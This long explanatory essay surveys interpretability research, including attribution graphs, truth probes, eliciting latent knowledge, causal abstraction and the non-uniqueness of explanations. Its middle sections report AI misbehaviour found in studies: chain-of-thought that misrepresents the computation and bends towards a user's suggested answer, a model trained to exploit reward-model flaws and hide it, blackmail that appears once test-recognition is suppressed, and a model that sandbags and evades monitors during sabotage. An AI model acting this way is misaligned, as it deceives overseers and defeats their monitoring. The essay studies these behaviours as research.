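In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two main parallel paths. One estimates the sum, combining "about 36" with "about 60" to get "about 92". The other computes the last digit, combining "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" to get "ends in 5". The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer.

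The last-digit path performs addition modulo 10, like the small networks that added on a circle, but Lindsey and colleagues describe it as a memorised table of one-digit sums. The model needs some intermediate step like this for the same reason that no weighted sum can compute exclusive-or. A single unit that detected "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers would have to respond to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Because its input is a weighted sum, its inputs for those two pairs add up to the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two inputs are both above the unit's threshold, at least one of the others must be too, so the unit will also respond to a wrong sum.

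When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. This method is correct, but the model hadn't used it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data and learned to do arithmetic through a separate process, so its explanations need not match how it calculates.

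### How researchers trace a computation

The two paths come from an *attribution graph*, a diagram of the steps that lead to one output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build one.

1. **Replace part of the model.** Attention layers in a transformer move information between words, and other layers process the information at each word. Researchers train a second network, a *cross-layer transcoder*, to imitate those other layers. Like a sparse autoencoder, it works with features, and the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million of them.
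2. **Match the original.** For the prompt under study, they copy the attention patterns from the original model and add a correction for everything the features fail to reproduce. The replacement then gives exactly the same output.
3. **Measure the links.** The contribution of one feature to a later one is its activation multiplied by the weight of the link between them. If one feature has an activation of 2 and a link of 1.5, and another has an activation of 4 and a link of −0.5, they contribute 3 and −2, so the later feature receives 1 in total.
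4. **Simplify.** They remove features and links that barely affect the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. Then people name the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

The corrections in step 2 can hide a large gap between the replacement and the original model. Without them, the best replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model picked the same next word as the original only about half the time, in a test that excluded the easiest words. Even when the corrections make the outputs match, the replacement may reach them by different steps, and another graph might fit equally well. Researchers therefore treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by intervening on the original model.

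For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for "ends in 6". The last-digit path weakened, the rough-size path stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98, as we would expect if the last digit now came from 9 + 9. But when they reversed "ends in 9", the model answered 91 rather than the 92 we would expect from 6 + 6. The interventions confirm that the model uses two partly separate paths, but the graph does not predict every digit.

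The model also uses the same features outside arithmetic problems. The "6 plus 9" feature is active when the model predicts the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That year is 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the first volume appeared. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998 instead. This is good evidence that the model has a general method for adding last digits, although nobody has explained how it recognises that a journal reference requires addition.

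The addition example is one of the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even the successful graphs show only a small fraction of what the model does. The graphs also take the attention patterns as given, so they show what information moves between words but not why. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to cover the attention patterns. Researchers from other organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have since worked with Anthropic to replicate and extend attribution graphs, according to Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research.

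### Written reasoning that works backwards

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call *chain of thought*. Unlike the explanation of 36 + 59, this text can affect the answer because it comes first, so it might be a better guide to the computation. Lindsey and colleagues compared three examples. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was working out the square root of 0.64, the graph showed that it did compute the root of 64, as it wrote. When it was working out the cosine of 23,423, it wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation.

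In the third example, the user asked the model to multiply this cosine by 5 and said he had got 4 by hand. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8. (The true value is about 0.76 if the angle is in radians.) A reader would see a calculation that led to 4, but according to the graph, the model had worked backwards, dividing the user's answer by 5 to get 0.8.

Interventions supported this account. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8, and when the researchers suggested other answers, the written reasoning led to those instead. In the square-root problem, the model reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested. But the researchers chose these prompts because they already suspected what they would find, so the examples show that written reasoning can misrepresent the computation, not how often it does.

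### The guarded diamond

People who rely on a language model often care less about how it computed an answer than about whether the answer matches what the model "knows", meaning the information it uses internally, whether or not it states that information. Researchers can look for at least three things inside such a model. Training on text could give it a model of the world and a model of what people say about the world, including their mistakes. Later training, which turns it into an assistant, could give it aims, meaning internal states that steer its outputs towards some result in many different situations.

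A model of the world and a model of what people say are hard to tell apart because they usually produce the same answers. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this difficulty with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show if the system carries out a given plan. People choose a plan whose forecast shows the diamond in its place.

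Suppose one plan lets a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The forecast would still show the diamond in place. But to make that forecast, the predictor may have had to represent the thief and the picture, so its activations could contain the information that the diamond is gone. Christiano, Cotra and Xu ask how we could train a second network, the *reporter*, to extract that information from the activations and output it.

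The reporter can be trained to give the right answer in cases where people know where the diamond is, but two very different reporters would pass this training.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Reporter that translates the predictor's information | Reporter that predicts what a person would believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | diamond | "The diamond is there" | "The diamond is there" |
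| Open theft | empty stand | "The diamond is gone" | "The diamond is gone" |
| Theft with a fake picture | diamond | "The diamond is gone" | "The diamond is there" |

The training data cover only the first two rows, where both reporters are right. Adding cases like the third row would make things worse if the picture also fooled the people who label the data, because training would then penalize the honest reporter. The two exclusive-or networks posed a similar problem, since they agreed on all the training data and differed elsewhere, but here people cannot check the cases where the reporters differ.

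Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered many ways to favour the translating reporter, such as preferring the simpler of the two reporters. But the predictor might represent the world in terms very unlike ours, and translating them could be more complicated than predicting what a person would believe. They found a possible counterexample to each proposal. Because they wanted a method that works even in the worst case, these counterexamples do not show that ordinary training will usually produce the wrong reporter. Whether it does is an empirical question that depends on how real networks store information.

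### Probes for truth

Probes that separate true statements from false ones are the simplest attempt to answer it. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a small network on a language model's activations for statements labelled true or false, and it did well on topics it had not been trained on. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, avoided labels altogether, which could in principle avoid the problem of fooled people. Their probe gives a probability p⁺ to a statement and p⁻ to its negation, and training minimises

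(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small if one of them is close to 0, so a probe can't get a low loss by answering 0.5 every time. A probe that gives 0.9 to "Paris is in France" and 0.1 to "Paris is not in France" has a loss of 0.01.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) tested both methods in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. Azaria and Mitchell's kind of probe failed on simple negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France", so it had not learned to detect truth in general. The method of Burns and colleagues has a deeper problem, because other properties besides truth also belong to a statement exactly when its negation lacks them. For example, a probe for "most people believe this" might give 0.9 to the myth that people use only 10% of their brains and 0.1 to its negation, and its loss would again be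 0.01. Farquhar and colleagues showed that this happens in practice in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023). When they added a character's opinion to each prompt, the probe could learn to detect the opinion.

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that experiments have to settle whether language models have beliefs. Some sceptics say that a system trained only to predict text has no reason to keep track of the truth, but Levinstein and Herrmann reply that doing so may be a good way to predict text.

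Later experiments have solved some of these problems. In *Truth Is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explain why probes fail on negated statements. They find two directions in the activations. One separates true from false in both ordinary and negated statements. The other also separates them, but with true and false swapped when a statement contains "not". A probe trained only on ordinary statements mixes the two directions, and training on both kinds of statement separates them.

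*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the diamond problem. The researchers fine-tuned models to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it mentioned Bob. They then trained probes on the Alice prompts and tested them on the Bob prompts. The models' outputs were much worse at separating true from false on the Bob prompts, and the best probe recovered 89% of that loss. On questions harder than those in the probe's training data, it recovered 75%. These models therefore contained both the truth and what Bob would say, and a probe could distinguish them. But the researchers had trained the models to switch between the two, and models with ordinary training may not keep them as separate.

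It is also unclear how widely a single probe applies. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained simple probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 and tested them on more realistic deception, such as hiding insider trading. With a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, the probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers, but the researchers think they are not yet a robust defence. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), Azizian and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct. Probes trained on different tasks had little in common and did not transfer well. Predicting correctness is different from detecting deception, so the two results are compatible. Neither study tests the case in the bottom row of the table, in which a model contains information that the people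 who label the data get wrong.

### Words a model is ready to use

A probe needs someone to choose the question in advance. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a method that instead lists words connected to a model's current activations. The *Jacobian lens* starts from the table of slopes J, which records how small changes to the activations in one layer affect the activations in the last. The researchers averaged these slopes over 1,000 prompts and over all later positions in the text. If h holds the activations and W is the table that the model uses to turn its last layer into scores for words, then, apart from some rescaling,

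word scores = W J h

A high score means that activations like these tend to make the model output the word at some point, even if it does not do so here. Averaging matters because it picks out words the model is generally ready to use, not only those it is about to produce.

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Across 50 similar prompts, such replacements produced the expected answer 70% of the time. Using attribution graphs, Lindsey and colleagues had similarly found that Claude 3.5 Haiku identifies Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas partly through features for Texas. Swapping these for features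 for California changes the answer to Sacramento.

These experiments are good evidence that language models use internal representations of spiders and states, connected in ways that match the facts. In that modest sense, language models contain accurate models of parts of the world. But people also write that spiders have eight legs, so the experiments would give the same results if the language models represented only what people say. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to test the language models on facts that most of the training text gets wrong.

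The lens also helps show what a model can report about itself. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model identified the passage as French, and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. So the model had information about the passage's language that it used when writing but not when answering questions.

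This may help explain the mismatch over 36 + 59, because a model can use information in a form that it doesn't draw on when answering questions about itself, but nobody has tested this explanation on that example. Using the lens to replace number words worked poorly, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest that models may handle small numbers elsewhere or represent them in a form that the lens misses.

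The lens is also limited to concepts that the model can express as a single unit of text, usually a short word, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. The directions for the few dozen most active words accounted for at most about 10% of the variation in the activations. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's work on its own models, although Hugging Face's *J-Space* reports reproducing a small example on an open model.

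### A model with a concealed aim

To test whether people can find a model's aims, researchers need a model whose aims they already know. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues made one for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Companies often train language models using a *reward model*, a second model that scores answers in place of human raters. The researchers trained a language model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it further, rewarding it for exploiting some of the flaws and for not admitting it.

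The model also began to exploit flaws that nobody had trained it to exploit. According to one document, reward models give higher scores to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself, and the model started adding such verses. This is why the researchers describe it as having an aim rather than just a collection of habits.

Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model, without knowing how it had been trained. Three of them had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the concealed aim. The fourth could only send prompts to the model and read its answers, and did not find the aim. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, the contest does not show whether examining the network was necessary. The training data contained documents that described the flaws, which would greatly help anyone who searched them. If a model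 developed an aim by accident, its training data would probably contain no such documents.

Lindsey and colleagues later examined the same model's internals. They found a feature for the reward-model flaws that was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the subject. When they gave the model the same sentences outside a conversation, the feature was active in only one. Suppressing this and related features changed the model's behaviour.

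| Behaviour | Before | After suppressing the features |
|---|---|---|
| Start a verse about the poem | about 48% | about 12% |
| Advise calling the emergency number after a question about law schools | 42% | 6% |
| Encourage voting after the same question | 56% | 0% |

The model's recommendation of chocolate as a soup ingredient had a different origin. It came mostly through direct links from cooking features, with only a weak contribution from the features for reward-model flaws. Training seems to have produced both a general aim and a separate habit of mentioning chocolate. Someone who saw only the recipes could not tell which of the two led the model to recommend it.

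The Jacobian lens also revealed signs of the concealed aim. Even on ordinary prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?", its top 25 words for this model often included "reward" and "bias", which never appeared there for a version without the aim. But Gurnee and colleagues knew which words to look for. An auditor who didn't would have to pick them out of a list made up mostly of words such as "chat" and "assistant".

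Aims are much harder to identify in a model that nobody has altered on purpose. In another test, Gurnee and colleagues put Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional company where it read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down. The lens showed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 trials, but did so in 13 when the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake".

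The result suggests that the model behaved well partly because it recognised a test, so its behaviour in tests may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. It is weaker evidence that the model wanted to avoid being shut down. Any good reader of the emails would think of leverage and threats, so those words could reflect the model's understanding of the story rather than an aim. The evidence about aims is good for models in which researchers planted one, but only suggestive for ordinary models.

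### Less to read on the page

Companies still rely heavily on written reasoning to notice when a model is misbehaving. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that the new model has lower *monitorability* than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that people or other programs are less able to detect misbehaviour by reading its reasoning. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. In tests that pushed it to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform without being noticed, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors while carrying out sabotage.

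These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade the monitors, so they show what it can do more than what it tends to do. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text. It also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks. That is encouraging, but if the flags depended partly on written reasoning, some of the drop could be because Astra's reasoning revealed less.

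Written reasoning has been useful partly because models need it for difficult tasks. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the directions that their lens identifies, Sonnet 4.5 got much worse at answering school mathematics problems directly, but its performance fell much less when it wrote out the steps. A model that can do more steps internally has less need to write them down. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses a "looped" transformer, which passes activations through the same layers repeatedly before producing a word. The experts Fortune interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until models' reasoning no longer appeared in words at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping written reasoning monitorable.

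## Whether a recovered explanation is unique and whether it is about the world

Much of the best evidence about what networks compute comes from interventions that had the effect an explanation predicted. This evidence is weaker if many rival explanations predict the same effect. Even if an explanation is right about the network, we can learn nothing from it about the disease, protein or planet being studied if the network relies on a shortcut, as it may.

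### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Even the counting network for the staircase lamp has more than one explanation. In one, h₁ counts the switches that are up, and h₂ cancels the count when both are. In another, h₁ detects whether at least one switch is up, h₂ detects whether both are, and the output means "at least one but not both".

We can compare the two explanations by running the network on (0, 1), where h₁ is 1, and replacing h₁ with 2, its value for (1, 1). If h₁ counts the switches that are up, the output should rise from 1 to 2. If h₁ only detects whether at least one switch is up, the output should stay at 1, because both inputs have at least one switch up. The output rises to 2, which favours counting. But if we only record whether the lamp is on, treating any output above 0.5 as "on", both explanations pass this test and every other swap of the same kind.

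In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a slightly larger network, with two hidden layers of three units, to compute exclusive-or. The network was small enough for them to list the possible explanations and check each one.

The researchers first looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that still do the task when everything else is removed. They found 85 that made no mistakes. They then tried to read each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", that was consistent with the units feeding into it. Each circuit had about 536 such readings on average, or more than 45,000 in total, not counting explanations that differed only by swapping the labels 0 and 1.

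They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms that build exclusive-or from logic gates and searching the network for units that responded to interventions just as the intermediate gates should. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

In further experiments, larger networks had more explanations. Increasing the size of the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median count of explanations from 38 to about 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to about 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. A bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

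There are so many explanations partly because the tests are easy to pass. A circuit for exclusive-or has to handle only four combinations of inputs, and it passes if its answers are right, whatever its exact outputs. The formula for modular addition had to fit about 1.4 million scores, which rules out far more alternatives. But researchers still disagree about whether the "clock" and the "pizza" are two algorithms or one.

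### Mappings that can fit anything

Because single units in a large network rarely match the steps of an algorithm, researchers train a mapping, φ, that translates activations into the algorithm's variables. To test it, they run the network on two inputs and translate both sets of activations. They replace one variable in the first set with its value from the second, translate the result back into activations and run the rest of the network. The mapping passes if the output matches the algorithm's output after the same replacement. The theory behind this test is called *causal abstraction*.

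Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if φ can be as complicated as we like, the test can't rule out any algorithm that solves the task. Under fairly mild assumptions, for any network and any algorithm that solve the same task, there is a mapping that matches the network to the algorithm. The main assumptions are that each layer's activations still determine the input exactly, and that some activations lead to each possible answer.

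A mapping can then work like an enormous lookup table. It identifies both inputs from their activations, then translates back to whatever activations make the network give the answer the algorithm requires. The algorithm's steps are in the mapping, and the network only has to produce the final answer.

This can also happen in practice. Sutter and colleagues used sentences that introduce two people and then begin to say that one gave something to the other. The task is to name the recipient, and the proposed algorithm checks the order of the names. A flexible mapping matched this algorithm perfectly to language models that had random weights and couldn't do the task.

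One remedy is to allow only simple mappings, such as those that treat each variable as a direction in the activations. In the largest model that Sutter and colleagues tested, such mappings became more successful during training, roughly in step with the model's ability. But this restriction assumes that networks store information in straight directions, and some information doesn't fit that assumption well. Claude, for example, tracks its position in a line of text along a curve.

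Simple mappings can mislead too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that writes "is" after singular subjects and "are" after plural ones. They add a unit that records whether the subject is male or female but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect the rest of the model.

Suppose this idle unit is −2 for "the man" and 2 for "the woman", and the model's own direction for grammatical number is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. The activations are then (−2, −1) for "the man" and (2, −1) for "the woman". Suppose also that a mapping reads only the diagonal between these two directions. Giving "the man" the position of "the woman" on that diagonal means adding 2 to both values, which gives (0, 1). The second value is now the one for plural, so the model writes "are".

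The test makes it look as if the subject's sex controls the verb, although the unit that records it has no effect on the verb. Changing that unit alone would reveal the mistake, but real models have no such isolated unit to change. The same paper reports finding false features of this kind in language models trained on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, suggest using generalisation and prediction to choose between mappings. One of the experiments with names supports this. The flexible mapping failed when the test sentences used names absent from the mapping's training data, as we would expect of a lookup table. But flexible mappings had worked on new sentences with familiar names, so the test cases need to differ enough from the training data.

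### A score that can prefer the worse circuit

Nobody can list every circuit in a large language model, so researchers use automated methods to propose candidates and a score to choose among them. The usual score is *faithfulness*, which measures how close the model's output probabilities stay to the original when researchers replace the signals on every connection outside the circuit. The replacements may be signals from another prompt, averages over many prompts, or zeros.

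In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits with better faithfulness scores also do better on new prompts. They compared pairs of circuits of the same size, found by the same method, in four language tasks. In most tasks, doing better meant giving the same answers as the full model more often. The table gives the share of pairs in which the circuit that did worse on new prompts had the better faithfulness score.

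| Method that found the circuits | Signals from another prompt | Average signals | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

Geng and colleagues think that the replacements are part of the cause. The units inside the circuit keep working but receive unusual inputs, which may disrupt some circuits more than others. To test this, they took 100 pairs that the score had ranked wrongly and restored some of the original signals outside the circuits. In 96 of the pairs, they found a restoration that corrected the ranking. Trying up to 50 restorations per pair made success more likely, but they counted only those that also worked on prompts they had not used in the search.

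In the cases counted in the table's first column, the worse circuit was worse by only about 1 to 2 percentage points on average. The researchers tested each circuit on 100 prompts with three sets of replacement signals, so in a task with one answer per prompt, a point is three answers out of 300, and some reversals may be due to chance. With zeros as the replacement signals, the losses could be much larger, averaging about 12 points for Edge-SP.

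The measure of quality is also imperfect, because Geng and colleagues had to replace the outside signals again when they measured how well a circuit answers new prompts. Their "better" circuit imitates the model's answers more closely under those conditions, which doesn't prove that it is closer to the model's real mechanism.

### Choosing between explanations

If several explanations pass the tests, we could choose the simplest. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend simplicity as a standard for interpretability, along with unification (explaining many phenomena with few principles). They acknowledge that researchers have yet to agree on how to measure simplicity. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their networks, and they question whether one extra unit is a good reason to reject a quite different account. We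 also have no reason to expect gradient descent to favor algorithms that are short in our vocabulary.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) question whether there has to be a single right way to divide up a network. Sparse autoencoders, for example, produce coarser or finer features depending on researchers' choices, which many people treat as a flaw. Biologists explain living things through organs, cells and molecules without needing to decide which level is the real one. Williams and colleagues think interpretability researchers should likewise choose the description that best serves their purpose.

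This works well for the staircase lamp, where "at least one switch is up" is a coarser version of the count and both descriptions can be right. It works less well for the results of Méloux and colleagues, who deliberately compared explanations with the same purpose and level of detail. If one explanation puts an intermediate step in one unit and another puts it somewhere else, we can't reconcile them by saying they belong to different levels.

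Ayonrinde and Jaburi take a position between these views, arguing that each network has only one underlying explanation, but that the best account of it for a given person depends on what that person already knows and wants to do. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can accept less detail than someone who has to guarantee that it is safe.

Scientists who only want a new hypothesis about the world have even less need for an exact explanation of the network. The formula that Lemos and colleagues extracted from their orbit network described the network slightly wrongly, and it predicted the planets' motion better as a result. To find out what a language model has learned or what its goals are, however, we need the right explanation of that particular model.

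### Link uncertainty

Sullivan argued in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that the main obstacle to learning about the world from a network is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the network to the phenomenon it models, rather than the network's opacity.

She compares similarly opaque networks. One classifies photographs of skin lesions as cancerous or harmless, and doctors have plenty of independent evidence that a lesion's appearance is related to cancer. Another was supposed to predict people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. There was no comparable evidence that the shape of a face is related to orientation, and the network could have been responding to grooming or to how people pose. A complete account of its computation might show which of these it used, but not why that feature is correlated with orientation.

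The work on gene regulation fits Sullivan's view. Biologists accepted that Sox2 helps Nanog bind because of an experiment in living cells, even though BPNet's layers remained almost as opaque as before. Kieval's architectural constraints can be seen as more evidence for the link between a model and the phenomenon it models, available before training begins.

But evidence that a link exists doesn't show that a particular network uses it. Doctors know what COVID-19 does to the lungs, yet DeGrave and colleagues had to test their networks to find out that the networks were responding to the letters on the film. Sullivan accepts that scientists need at least a rough idea of what a model responds to. Opacity therefore matters more than her slogan suggests, because scientists can't tell which link needs evidence until they know what the network uses.

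### A source of ideas

Philosophers of science often distinguish between how scientists arrive at an idea and how they justify it. Eamon Duede argued in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023) that an opaque network can safely help scientists arrive at an idea if they justify it without relying on the network.

One of his examples is about mathematical knots, which are closed loops in space. Mathematicians describe a knot with geometric quantities, such as a volume, and with algebraic ones, such as a whole number called the signature. In 2021, DeepMind researchers working with mathematicians trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry. They then measured how much each input affected the prediction, and three stood out. This led the mathematicians to a conjecture that turned out to be false, and then to a corrected version, which they proved. The proof doesn't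 depend on the network, so the network's opacity can't weaken it.

André Curtis-Trudel and colleagues describe a related role, in which a network gives scientists a reason to *pursue* an idea, which is weaker than a reason to believe it. Suppose an idea has a 10% chance of being right, a test costs 1 unit and a discovery would be worth 50 units. Testing the idea has an expected gain of 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4 units, even though the idea is probably false. Goodfire's Alzheimer's result may likewise justify a larger study even though it is too uncertain to accept.

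On this view, it matters less that explanations are not unique, because scientists can test several and keep the one that survives. That is practical for a handful of candidates but not for 45,000. It also doesn't help when people rely on the network's output directly. A biologist who uses an AlphaFold structure without testing it can base her confidence only on AlphaFold's record.

### A horse that really can count

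In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was responding to tiny movements his questioners made without realising. Researchers often compare networks that rely on shortcuts to Clever Hans.

Florian Boge has a different worry, that a network may succeed because it has found a real feature of its target for which people have no concept. He calls this the "Actually Smart Hans" problem. Boge thinks that networks can develop "functional concept proxies", internal structures that let them do some of what concepts let us do. We can name a proxy if it corresponds to a concept we already have, as with "mine" and "yours" in Othello, but otherwise science may gain predictions without any gain in human understanding.

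This would limit both of the previous proposals. Scientists can't test an idea that nobody can state, and they can't gather evidence for a link if they don't know what it is supposed to connect.

It is also hard to tell whether a network has learned about its subject or is relying on incidental cues. Pfungst showed that the horse Clever Hans relied on cues from his questioners by testing him with people who didn't know the answer. Researchers can test a network in a similar way by changing the conditions and seeing whether it still succeeds. But networks that predict race from X-rays passed that kind of test, and researchers still can't say how much of the signal comes from patients' bodies.

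People may sometimes be able to invent the missing concept. If mathematicians had not already known about powers modulo a prime, the networks that learned multiplication might have looked like an Actually Smart Hans until someone thought of arranging the numbers as powers. The chess experiments suggest that people may be able to learn a concept from examples before anyone can name it, although the evidence that the grandmasters learned the concepts themselves is weak.

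Boge's problem will be harder to solve if a feature depends on thousands of small influences that all interact. People might then be able to locate the feature in a network, and even use it, without ever being able to reason with it as a concept.

### Interpreting afterwards or building mechanisms in

Researchers can train a network purely to predict and try to interpret it later, or design the training so that the network forms mechanisms people can recognise. Posner and colleagues favour the second approach. They point out that interpretability methods examine the model, so these methods can't find a mechanism in the world that the model never learned.

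Posner and colleagues define a mechanism as a pair, (V, f), where V contains the objects involved and their properties, and f describes how they change. For gravity, V would contain the masses and positions of bodies, and f would be Newton's law together with the rule for how forces move them. The same mechanism works for a planet, a moon or a falling stone, so a system that had learned it would not have to relearn it for each new object. Posner and colleagues want AI systems to explain as many observations as possible with as few reusable mechanisms as possible. Their paper is a proposal for how to design such systems, and they support it largely by pointing to the failures of networks trained only to predict.

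In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made a case for interpretable models, mainly for high-stakes decisions in medicine and criminal justice. She argued that a separate explanation of an opaque model must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that always agreed with the model could replace it. One of her examples is a short list of rules based on age, sex and earlier offences. It predicted whether people would be arrested again about as accurately as COMPAS, a secret commercial formula that American courts use.

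Rudin also argued that non-uniqueness can be an advantage, because if many different models fit the data about equally well, there is a good chance that at least one is simple enough to understand. This argument is strongest for data that already come in meaningful columns, such as age. A photograph or a DNA sequence has no such columns, and finding the right ones may be most of the scientific work. Rudin accepts that interpretable models can take more effort and expertise to build.

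A readable model may also be wrong. If astronomers had built Ptolemy's circles into a network, they would have understood it completely, but its design would have kept them from discovering that the Earth moves. Lemos and colleagues avoided this problem because they could build in assumptions that Newton had already worked out.

Interpreting a network after training leaves it free to learn patterns its designers didn't expect, as BPNet did with the spacing of Nanog's motifs. But the interpretation takes a lot of work, and it may produce several rival explanations or show that the network learned only correlations.

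Training can also encourage reusable mechanisms without specifying them. When Méloux and colleagues trained small networks to compute several logical functions at once, each network had fewer valid explanations, perhaps because it had less spare capacity. But adding functions beyond four reduced the number of explanations little further.
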